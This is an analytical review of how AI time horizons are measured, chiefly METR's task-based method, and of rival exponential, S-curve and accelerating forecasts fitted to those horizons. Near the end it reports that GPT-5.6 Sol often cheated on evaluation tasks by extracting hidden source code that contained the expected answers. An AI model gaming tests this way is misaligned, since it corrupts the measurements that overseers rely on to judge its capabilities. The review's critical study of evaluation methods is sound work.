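Later work suggests that the decline depends on how developers train a model. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that studies consistently find accuracy rising with reasoning length and then falling. *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) reports that forcing a model to continue whenever it tries to stop eventually makes its output repetitive and less accurate. But *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that rewarding good reasoning during training removed the decline in a model that answers questions about sound.

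*How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) tests several reasoning models on 500 maths problems and sorts each model's answers into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from a peak of 93.3% to 44.4% in the group with the longest answers. The drop was about 27 points for QwQ-32B, which Alibaba released two months later, and only a few points for Alibaba's still newer Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Some of the decline must come from harder problems needing longer answers, because this method does not compare answers to the same question. The drop shrinks with each newer model, but three models would fall into that order by chance one time in six, and all three date from 2025.

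## METR's time horizons: how much of the trend comes from the measurement

An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes on half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, reported that the horizons of leading AIs had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The fitting method does not use release dates, so it does not create this growth. But the speed of the growth depends on which tasks METR uses, and its exponential form depends on measuring ability in human time.

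### How METR makes one point

Kwa and colleagues used 170 tasks, mostly in software, that take people between about a second and 30 hours. One of the shortest is to identify which of four files is a shell script, and one eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies thirtyfold. METR uses four steps to turn an AI's results on these tasks into a time horizon.

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task against the clock. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. If there is no usable time, METR relies on an estimate.
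2. The AI attempts each task about eight times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of passing to the length of the task.
4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, which simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β),

where p is the chance of passing, t is the task's length, h is the horizon and β sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is 1/2, whatever the value of β. The 80% horizon, the length at which the AI passes four times in five, is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

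Suppose that an AI attempts three tasks eight times each.

| Task length | Passes | Pass rate | Curve with h = 56 minutes and β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 7 of 8 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| 56 minutes | 4 of 8 | 50% | 50% |
| 392 minutes | 1 of 8 | 12.5% | 12.5% |

The AI's horizon is 56 minutes, and its 80% horizon is 14 minutes. Real results don't fit this neatly, so METR chooses the values of h and β that make the observed passes and fails most probable. It also gives a task less weight if it belongs to a large family of similar tasks.

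The 56-minute horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and AIs usually finish several times faster. An AI's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it passed about a third every time, failed another third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

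Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, point out that these calculations do not use release dates. If newer AIs were no better than older ones, their curves would cross 50% at similar task lengths and the graph would be flat. METR uses the dates only afterwards, when it fits a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons. Kwa and colleagues got a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240.

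The trend line goes through models that were at the frontier when they were released, so it describes a series of records, which rises by construction. But chance alone cannot explain a rise this large. Horizons grew about 3,300-fold, from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, while the uncertainty in a single horizon has typically been a factor of two in either direction. There is clearly a trend, and the harder questions are how fast horizons are growing and whether the shape of the trend means anything.

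### Running every reasonable analysis

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who had used the Beatles experiment to expose researcher degrees of freedom, later proposed a way of dealing with them in *Specification Curve* (2015). They recommended listing every analysis that fits the theory, is statistically valid and does not merely repeat another. The researcher runs all of these analyses, plots the results in order of size and marks which choices produced which results, then tests whether the whole set of results could have come from data with no effect.

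Simonsohn and colleagues tried the method on a report that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. An analyst of the storm data must decide, among other things, which extreme storms to leave out, how to measure the femininity of a name and what kind of regression to use. They counted 1,728 reasonable combinations of these choices, of which 37 gave a statistically significant result. They then shuffled the names among the hurricanes 500 times and ran all 1,728 analyses on each shuffled data set. In 425 of the 500, at least 37 analyses were significant, for a p-value of 0.85.

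In the real data, 1,704 of the 1,728 estimates had the predicted sign, but the p-value for that result was 0.16. It was that high because every analysis used the same storms, so a chance pattern in the data would push nearly all the estimates in the same direction.

The method can also confirm a finding. Simonsohn and colleagues applied it to an experiment in which employers received fictitious CVs, some with distinctively Black names. CVs with those names got fewer callbacks in all 90 analyses, and the difference was significant in 85 of them. The overall p-value was below 0.002.

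A full specification curve for METR's trend would calculate a doubling time for every combination of reasonable choices of tasks, human times, success curve and set of AIs. METR's published checks mostly change one choice at a time, so they cover only some of these combinations.

Agreement among the checks is also weaker evidence than it seems. For example, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 204 days for the 80% horizon, almost the same as for the 50% horizon. But both horizons come from the same fitted curve, which has only two adjustable parameters, and Thomas Kwa of METR later warned that they are not fully independent estimates.

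### Replacing the tasks

In January 2026 METR replaced its original task suite, TH1.0, with a larger one, TH1.1. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, so 102 of the original 170 remain unchanged in the new suite of 228. The table shows the doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR gave them.

| Period | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
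| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The two trends since 2019 agree partly because METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 on the new suite, so both start from the same three old points. For the period since 2023, where all the TH1.1 points are new, estimated yearly growth rose from about 4.6-fold with the old suite to 6.9-fold with the new one. The new tasks lowered the time horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. The two trends did not use exactly the same AIs, which may account for some of the difference between them.

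METR noted that the new doubling time lies inside the old interval. That is a lenient test, because the interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites share most of their tasks. METR thought the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty, which it called a natural result of choosing tasks without a rigid rule.

The infrastructure that runs the AIs changed at the same time. On the original tasks, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78 under the new system, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 minutes to 164. METR attributed most of the overall shift to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

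The longest tasks have the weakest evidence behind them. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR timed people on only five of them and used estimates for the other 26. In May 2026 it added a warning to its results page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

### Replacing the curve

In March 2026, Alexander Barry of METR examined many of the remaining choices, concentrating on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest 50% horizon. The task suite has few tasks that such a capable model usually fails, so the estimate of its 50% horizon depends heavily on the assumed curve. The table shows how Opus 4.6's horizon changed.

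| Analysis | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| Treating every task over 8 hours as an 8-hour task | about 10 to 11 h |
| Other success curves | as low as about 8 h |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | 7 h 11 min |
| Leaving out public tasks and correcting for errors | 5 h 20 min |

Barry tried about a dozen curves, including some with no fixed formula. Most of the alternatives gave lower 50% horizons for recent AIs, though usually within METR's wide error bars. The horizon estimates differed by a factor of about 1.5 for Opus 4.6 and generally by less for other AIs.

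The standard curve's horizon estimate is sensitive to failures on very short tasks. When Barry changed Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to passes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there make the fitted curve shallower. A shallower curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which raises the estimated horizon.

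Barry also compared the curves by hiding one family of tasks at a time and predicting the AI's results on it from the rest. A simpler model in which every AI has the same β predicted best. METR's standard method estimates a separate β for each AI, which apparently adds more noise than information.

The public tasks make up about 15% of the suite, and leaving them out changed most AIs' horizons by only 5% to 10%. The 40% drop for Opus 4.6 came almost entirely from RE-Bench, five eight-hour tasks in machine-learning research. On four of these tasks, its predecessor, Opus 4.5, passed no more than half the time, while Opus 4.6 passed at least 86% of the time. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thought the result probably showed how much a few tasks can move one estimate.

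These changes are large for a single AI but affect the long trend much less. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes in March 2023. If Opus 4.6's was 719 minutes in February 2026, the horizon doubled about 7.5 times, or once every 141 days. If it was 431 minutes, as results on the private tasks suggest, the doubling time was 157 days. The same changes would shift a trend covering a year or less far more, because it contains fewer doublings.

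### Errors in the human times

People vary in how long they take to do the same task. Barry estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and that 80% of the estimates METR uses when it has no timing fall within a factor of four. With errors this large, many of the tasks listed as longest are probably shorter than their listed lengths, because of regression to the mean. This would inflate the horizons of the strongest AIs in particular.

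Nobody can remove the errors in the task lengths directly, so Barry estimated their effect by adding more error. He multiplied the task lengths by random factors of known size, measured how much the horizon rose as the errors grew, and extrapolated back to zero error. This gave the figure of 7 h 38 min for Opus 4.6. There are no data in the range he extrapolated into, and he could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0% to 60%.

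Kwa argues that such errors matter little for the slope. In the original study, adding random noise to the human times had little effect, because the task lengths span a factor of roughly 10,000. Errors that change all the times by the same factor matter even less. If METR's professionals took twice as long as they should have, every horizon would be twice as long, but the doubling time would stay the same.

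Errors that vary with task length are more serious. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a set of bugs from real software projects, using annotators' time estimates instead of measured times. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They then timed professionals on four bugs that the annotators had estimated at under 15 minutes. The fixes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The annotators had probably underestimated the easy tasks by more than the hard ones, which made weak AIs look worse and growth look faster.

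The same thing could happen at the other end of METR's suite, where most of the task lengths are estimates. Kwa credits his colleague Tom Cunningham with pointing out that a systematic error in those estimates could distort the apparent speed-up in 2025.

Task lengths also depend on who is timed. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own code as the staff who maintained it. One fix required simple comments in ten files. It took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 93, and none of three AIs managed it in about 30 attempts. METR therefore describes its task lengths as the time needed by someone new to the project.

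### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AIs by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on the 228 tasks of TH1.1 and the results of 26 AIs. They used item response theory, which estimates test-takers' abilities and questions' difficulties together from right and wrong answers, to give each task a difficulty based on which AIs passed it. They then used a flexible curve to relate difficulty to human time.

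The difficulty of tasks for AIs rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the time people need to do them, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Tasks that take people 25 minutes were hardly more difficult for AIs than tasks that take 3 minutes. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 to 30 minutes has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grow tenfold.

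Time spent on overhead in short tasks may explain part of this. In the original METR study, Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of people at work and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, participants spent between 25% and 75% of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead lengthens a task for people without making it much harder for an AI.

Nguyen and Fithian compared their two models with the shared-β version of METR's method, which had done best in Barry's test. They hid a fifth of the task families at a time, and their models predicted the hidden results better on all twelve measures they used. Much of the gain came from six AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The difference was within the margin of error for most individual AIs, so the evidence for the flat stretch comes from the AIs taken together. The flat stretch matters for judging whether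 progress sped up in 2024, because several AIs from that period had horizons in this range.

Nguyen and Fithian also replaced the horizons with the ability scores from the item response model, which have no connection to minutes. After they stretched and shifted these scores to match METR's scale, the scores reproduced METR's published points almost exactly, with an R² of 0.996, and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own time horizons did. They concluded that METR's method may be measuring a general ability to pass the tasks and then expressing it in minutes.

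The shared-β version of the formula shows why this happens. At the best fit, the total number of passes the curve predicts must equal the number the AI achieved. For given task lengths and a given β, the predicted total rises steadily with h, so only one value of h gives the right total. If every AI attempts the same tasks equally often and all tasks have equal weight, the horizon therefore depends only on how many attempts an AI passed, not on whether the passes came on short or long tasks. METR's standard method fits a separate β for each AI, so this holds only approximately.

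### Minutes as a scale of ability

One objection is that if a horizon is essentially a test score in different units, the graph's exponential growth may come from the units on its vertical axis. In the formula, ability corresponds to log h, so equal steps in ability multiply the horizon by equal factors. An AI whose ability on the test improved steadily would therefore show exponential growth in minutes.

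METR reports that the first GPT-4 passed 23% of the time on HCAST, the collection that supplied most of the longer tasks in the original suite, and that o3 passed 65%. The pass rate rose less than threefold, while the horizon rose 17-fold, from 5.4 to 94 minutes. Each doubling of the horizon corresponded to a gain of about ten percentage points in the pass rate.

Treating minutes as a direct measure of ability also has odd consequences. On the new suite, METR estimated a time horizon of 101 minutes for Claude Opus 4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released eleven weeks later. On that scale, the 113-minute gap between the two models is larger than the 101-minute gap between Opus 4 and an AI that could do nothing.

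Supporters of the measure reply that human time is a meaningful unit. Two hours of work is twice as much as one, whereas a test score of 60% does not represent twice the ability of a score of 30%. Nguyen and Fithian, despite their criticisms, regard the link to an outside scale as the key idea of METR's graph and an advantage over unitless scores. Kwa defends the horizon as an intuitive way to compare AIs with people.

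AI success also didn't have to be related to human time, and in some other areas the link is weak or absent. When METR tried the method on tasks about understanding videos, human time was only weakly related to AI success. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and an AI's success rate, although price should roughly reflect the hours of work.

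Even in software, a change that makes a task take people longer can make it easier for a model. Kwa and colleagues made one search task messier by giving the files meaningless names and changing the wording of the question. The average human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but the success rate of OpenAI's o1 also rose, from 34% to 50%.

Both sides can be right because they are discussing different claims. METR's data support the claim that AIs can complete software tasks of exponentially growing length, measured by how long the tasks take people, over the period covered. The claim that AIs are becoming exponentially more capable also assumes that ability is proportional to minutes, which the data cannot establish. Rival curves for the horizons over time cannot establish it either, since they also describe growth in minutes. Kwa notes that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree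 of automation, partly because the remaining failures may take people longer to fix.

### Shuffling the human times

A permutation test could directly check whether human time predicts AI success. The analyst would keep each AI's result on each task, shuffle the human times among the tasks, refit the curve and measure how well time predicts success. Repeating this 999 times would show how strong a link chance can produce. Kwa and colleagues, Barry, and Nguyen and Fithian do not report such a test. Kwa and colleagues and Barry did multiply the human times by random factors, but that weakens the link without removing it.

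The test would almost certainly reject chance on the whole suite. In the original study, the logarithm of human time accounted for 83% of the variation in average success rates. Random times for 170 tasks would account for about 0.6% on average. The chance figure would be somewhat higher because tasks in the same family resemble each other, and the analyst would need to shuffle whole families to account for this. But no realistic adjustment would bring the figure near 83%.

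Shuffling only the tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes would be more informative. Much of the overall link between human time and AI success comes from the contrast between tasks that take seconds, which nearly all recent AIs pass, and tasks that take hours. It is an open question whether human time predicts success better than chance within the 2-to-30-minute range, where the success rate is flat.

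The test would not show whether AIs have improved, because shuffling the human times does not change how many attempts each AI passed. If the analyst keeps β at its original value, the shared-β formula gives every AI the same horizon as before, so METR's trend does not change. In the invented example, the AI passed 12 of 24 attempts. If the shuffle relabels the tasks so that it passed the 392-minute task seven times, the 8-minute task four times and the 56-minute task once, its horizon is still 56 minutes, although it now does best on the longest task.

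If the analyst refits β, it will usually fall close to zero, because the shuffled times no longer predict anything. The horizon is then roughly

typical task length × (s / (1 − s))^(1/β),

where s is the AI's overall pass rate. With β = 0.05, an AI that passes 60% of its attempts has a horizon about 3,300 times the typical task length, and one that passes 70% has a horizon about 23 million times that length. These numbers are absurd, but their logarithms could still rise in a nearly straight line over the years. The R² of the trend would therefore be the wrong test statistic. To test whether horizons grow over time, the analyst has to shuffle the release dates instead, among all the AIs that METR has measured and not only the record-setters.

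## Exponential, S-curve or faster: rival curves for the same time horizons

Time horizons have clearly grown, but a forecast for 2030 depends on both the speed and shape of that growth. Analysts have fitted exponential curves, S-curves and curves that reach infinity to nearly the same horizons. An S-curve with a ceiling of three to four hours failed almost as soon as it appeared. Exponential growth has held up, though at nearly twice the speed METR first estimated. The data are not yet sufficient to distinguish it from gradually accelerating growth.

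### METR's first comparison

When METR introduced the time-horizon measure in 2025, it compared three curves for AIs released between early 2019 and March 2025. According to METR, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date. The exponential had an R² of 0.98 and doubled about every seven months.

The other two curves do badly in a rough calculation. Each curve has to pass through GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds in February 2019 and o3's horizon of 92 minutes in April 2025. The table shows the horizon each curve then gives for GPT-4, released in March 2023.

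| Curve | Horizon for GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Straight line | 61 minutes |
| Exponential | 6 minutes |
| Hyperbola | 6 seconds |
| METR's original measurement | about 5 minutes |

The hyperbola would also have reached infinity less than a day after o3's release.

An R² of 0.98 doesn't rule out other curve shapes. It describes the fit to the logarithms of horizons that rose about 2,800-fold, so the remaining 2% of variation corresponds to a typical error of roughly a factor of 1.4, which could hide a gentle bend.

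METR gave two reasons for not using an S-curve. It had seen no sign of growth slowing, and the early part of an S-curve looks like an exponential, so small changes in the data can move the estimated ceiling enormously. The first is evidence against a ceiling close to current horizons. The second means only that the data cannot locate a ceiling, so it is not evidence against a more distant one.

### An S-curve with its inflection in the past

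In February 2026, Ge and colleagues argued that METR had ruled out a plateau too quickly. They fitted a logistic S-curve to 15 record-setting AIs, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025). The curve's inflection point, where it is steepest and halfway to its ceiling, was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. They concluded that a plateau might come soon, but they considered continued exponential growth plausible and did not offer the curve as a forecast.

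The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27 squared minutes, compared with 340 for METR's exponential, so their typical misses were about 5 and 18 minutes. The choice of unit matters a great deal, as three invented predictions show.

| AI | Measured horizon | Invented prediction | Prediction too high by | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 1 minute | 30× | 0.9 |
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 8 minutes | 2× | 16 |
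| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 150 minutes | 1.1× | 169 |

The prediction for GPT-5 is proportionally by far the most accurate, yet it adds ten times as much to the total squared error as the prediction for GPT-4. A curve that minimises squared error in minutes will therefore depend almost entirely on the newest few AIs. METR had fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where a twofold miss counts the same at any length. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two curves minimise different errors and that they had measured the fit on the same data they used to choose the curve.

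Measurement error also weakens the comparison. With the usual twofold uncertainty in a single horizon, GPT-5's true value could be between about 70 and 270 minutes, and misses of 5 and 18 minutes are both small compared with that range. A simulated null would show how often an S-curve fitted to data from a true exponential, with noise of this size, has an inflection point that has already passed.

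Newer AIs soon provided a more direct test, and their estimated horizons exceeded the fitted curve's ceiling. The curve reaches half its ceiling on the inflection date, which falls between the releases of o3 (92 minutes) and xAI's Grok 4 (110 minutes), so the ceiling must be between three and four hours. METR had already published a horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but that model was not among the 15 AIs. Two weeks after the preprint's date, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and in May 2026 it estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

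METR measured the last two models with its new task suite, which had raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%. On that scale, the S-curve's ceiling might be five or six hours, still well below the low end of Mythos's interval. The original exponential was also too low. Extending it from o3 at one doubling every 207 days gives about four hours for February 2026, a third of the estimate for Opus 4.6. The results are still consistent with exponential growth, but with a doubling time shorter than seven months.

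### Stacking S-curves

Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason to expect a plateau. They modeled an AI's ability as the product of two S-curves, one for the basic language model and one for training it to reason step by step, which OpenAI introduced with o1 in September 2024. They argued that new technologies tend to improve fastest just after they are introduced, so the gains from reasoning might soon run out.

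They proved a theorem about a simplified case, in which several S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points multiply together. On a logarithmic scale, the product becomes a sum. Before the first inflection point, every curve adds its full rate of growth. Each curve stops contributing once it levels off, so the overall growth rate falls in steps, reaching zero after the last curve levels off. The combined curve can look like one long exponential that suddenly ends.

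In this simplified case, growth on a logarithmic scale can only slow down. METR's doubling times are shorter since 2023 than since 2019, so the data do not follow that pattern. The version that Ge and colleagues fitted avoids the problem by adding the reasoning curve only for AIs trained to reason, which requires extra parameters. Its estimated inflection points are 21 November 2024 for basic models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

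The argument is most useful as a warning about extrapolation. If exponential growth depends on a new technology arriving whenever an old one reaches its limits, it will continue only as long as researchers keep finding new ones. But enough stacked S-curves can explain past exponential growth, and the past data can't show whether another curve will follow.

### Four curves that fit equally well

The clearest evidence that the data cannot settle the shape comes from Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. Moss applied item response theory to the AIs' results on individual tasks and modelled ability over time in four ways:

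- a straight line, which means exponential growth in horizons
- a quadratic curve, which accelerates
- a power law, which can be slower or faster than exponential
- a saturating curve, which has a ceiling

Moss compared the four curves using a score for how well each one predicts an observation when fitted to all the other observations. The scores differed by at most about six points, which Moss treated as a tie. The exponential curve had a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1).

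The forecasts differed widely. The table shows when the 50% horizon would reach one month and 125 years, with 95% intervals. Moss linked the 125-year threshold to an automated coder in the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario.

| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line (exponential growth) | Sept 2028 (Mar 2028–May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031–Oct 2033) |
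| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027–Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (July 2028–Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027–Jan 2029) | June 2030 (Dec 2028–Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

Moss pointed out that the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exactly known. The intervals also assume that the chosen curve is right, so those for the straight line don't reflect that a quadratic curve would fit equally well and bring the 125-year date forward by two and a half years.

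Moss also tried a curve with a singularity, a date on which the horizon becomes infinite. The Bayesian estimate of that date hardly moved from the prior, the range of plausible dates chosen before looking at the data, so it mostly reflected the starting assumption.

The power law allows growth to be slower than exponential, but the data did not support slower growth. A METR researcher replied that the analysis used only the new task suite, whose record starts in 2024, and that some of the curves would probably fit the older AIs badly. Moss repeated the analysis with all the AIs since 2019. The scores differed by even less, about three points, although the older AIs introduced a kink that no single smooth curve followed well.

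The data contain thousands of recorded attempts but only a few dozen AIs. The attempts help estimate each AI's ability, but the shape of the trend depends on how ability changes across AIs over time. METR had re-estimated only 14 of its 33 AIs when it launched the new suite, and four curves can easily pass near 14 points.

Moss also questioned METR's 80% horizons. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AIs, so an AI that passes a typical one-hour task 80% of the time may pass a randomly chosen one much less often. Moss therefore estimated that the 80% horizon for random tasks is about a tenth of the one for typical tasks. METR's researchers replied that their method already comes closer to measuring random tasks. Switching between the two definitions shifts Moss's forecasts of when AIs will reach a 125-year horizon at 80% success by 10 to 20 months, less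 than switching between an exponential and a quadratic curve does.

### Faster than exponential

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, relied partly on time horizons growing faster than exponentially. In the faster curve of its supporting forecast, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. The AI Futures Model makes a similar assumption through a parameter called d, the ratio of each doubling's difficulty to that of the previous one. If d is 1, every doubling is equally hard. At the model's standard value of 0.92, each doubling is 8% less difficult than the one before.

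The effect is easiest to see if d applies directly to calendar time. If the next doubling takes T months, then n doublings take

T + Td + Td² + … + Tdⁿ⁻¹ = T × (1 − dⁿ) / (1 − d).

When d is below 1, the total time taken never exceeds T / (1 − d), however many doublings there are, so the horizon becomes infinite after that much time. The hyperbola in von Foerster's population formula is the case d = 0.5. METR's rejection of a hyperbola therefore doesn't rule out a value of d like 0.92, which gives much gentler acceleration.

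This calculation starts from Opus 4.5's horizon of about 5 hours in November 2025 and uses Moss's 4.3 months as the time for the next doubling. At 2,000 working hours a year, 125 years of work is 250,000 hours, which is 15.6 doublings from 5 hours.

| d | Horizon in Nov 2026 | Reaches 125 years of work | Becomes infinite | Date at which the horizon was 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 35 hours | June 2031 | never | March 2021 |
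| 0.95 | 38 hours | November 2029 | January 2033 | January 2019 |
| 0.92 | 41 hours | February 2029 | May 2030 | December 2016 |

Changing d from 0.92 to 1 delays the 125-year date by more than two years, but lowers the horizon after one year by only 6 hours, far less than the uncertainty in any measurement. After two years the horizon would be about 680 hours with d at 0.92 and 240 hours with d at 1, a difference that good measurements could detect. The AI Futures Model applies d to research progress instead of calendar time and includes AI speeding up research, so its dates differ from these, but a lower d also brings them forward.

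The last column shows each curve extrapolated backwards. GPT-2 had a horizon of 2 seconds in February 2019, so a d of about 0.95 would fit both that point and the recent doubling time. This is weak evidence for acceleration, because an exponential whose doubling time changed once would also fit both.

In June 2025 the blogger titotal criticised the *AI 2027* forecast, mainly because a curve whose doubling times keep shrinking reaches infinity within a few years almost regardless of where it starts. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one is 10% shorter, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months whether it starts at 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds. The current horizon, the only quantity METR had measured, therefore has little influence on the forecast. titotal also argued that the curve fitted METR's past data poorly and had no convincing theoretical basis.

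Eli Lifland, who worked on the forecast, accepted some of the criticisms and corrected errors, but defended faster-than-exponential growth. He argued that an AI able to do any task people can do, however long, would have an infinite horizon, so growth must become faster than exponential before such an AI arrives. He also argued that someone who can carry out a one-year project probably needs few new skills for a two-year project, whereas going from one hour to two may require several.

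The argument from infinite horizons is sound, but it doesn't show when the acceleration starts. Horizons could grow exponentially until 2035 and then jump. The argument about skills would support a d below 1 now, but it is a guess about tasks far longer than any METR has timed. It also depends on what counts as a long task. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a group of people could divide them up. Few 125-year tasks would count by that standard, so a horizon that long may have little practical meaning.

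### Running out of tasks

The measurements of the newest AIs might separate these curves, but they are also the least reliable. In January 2026, METR (2026) acknowledged that its new suite had few tasks that these AIs could not complete. If an AI passed every task, METR's formula would give no finite horizon. If it fails only a handful, its horizon depends on those few tasks. A small gain in ability can then produce a large jump in the horizon, so an apparent acceleration could come from the suite alone.

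The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, or about 3.6 doublings, which is nearly 16 months of growth at Moss's rate. Analysis choices also matter more for the longest horizons. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a single modelling mistake had lowered recent AIs' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and earlier AIs' by less. Because the reduction was uneven, it changed the curve's shape as well as its height.

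METR's warning in May that values above 16 hours are unreliable came with the result for Mythos. A month later it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the AI often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) gave three estimates:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours |
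| Discard them | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

An analyst could cite the lowest figure, which is below the estimate for Opus 4.6, as evidence of a plateau, or the highest as evidence of a singularity. METR considered none of the figures robust.

In November 2026, METR published results from a new task suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, write that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure. METR added much longer tasks and open-ended tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that horizons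 are doubling every 3.6 months.

A working week is about 40 hours, which is close to all three values of d in the calculation above. The doubling time of 3.6 months is shorter than Moss's 4.3 months, as faster-than-exponential growth would imply. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is within the range of 89 to 131 days that METR estimated from the previous suite, depending on the starting year. The results are therefore consistent with exponential growth but don't rule out other curves.

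They are a problem for Ge and colleagues' two-part curve. An S-curve can at most double after its inflection point, so the reasoning curve could at most double the horizon after 6 June 2026, and by then the curve for basic models would have had little growth left. If horizons have doubled every 3.6 months since June, they had grown nearly threefold by late November. The change of task suite makes this comparison uncertain, but the plateau has not yet appeared.

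Most human times in the new suite are estimates, so errors in them could affect the shape of the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertain human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The check did not test whether METR's stronger professionals attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look too short and could also make the doubling time wrong.

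### How the forecasts did

Several people made numerical forecasts before the measurements came in. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited a forecast from 14 January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about 5 hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and Cotra raised this to 24 because recent growth might be faster. The forecast's 20th percentile was 15 hours and its 80th was 40. By early March, with Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra thought the forecast was much too conservative.

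The *AI 2027* forecast missed in the opposite direction. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) read the scenario's faster curve as giving an 80% horizon of 4 hours at the end of 2025. At the time of the comment, GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes. The longest 80% horizon METR had reported by the end of that year was 32 minutes, though it later put Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, at 42 minutes. If the horizon doubles about every four months, the curve was ten months to a year ahead of the measurements.

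The table compares the forecasts with later results. The first and last rows extend a published doubling time from a measured horizon.

| Forecast | Made | Predicted horizon | Later measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's 207-day doubling, from o3 | 2025 | 4 hours in February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| *AI 2027*'s faster curve, 80% success | April 2025 | 4 hours at the end of 2025 | 32 to 42 minutes |
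| Ge and colleagues' S-curve | February 2026 | never above 3 to 4 hours | about 12 hours in February 2026 |
| Cotra | January 2026 | 24 hours at the end of 2026 | about 40 hours in November 2026 |
| Moss's 4.3-month doubling, from Opus 4.5 | early 2026 | 35 hours in November 2026 | about 40 hours |

Exponential growth at the recent rate did best, though the comparison covered only one year. Forecasters who relied on the average rate since 2019 expected too little growth.

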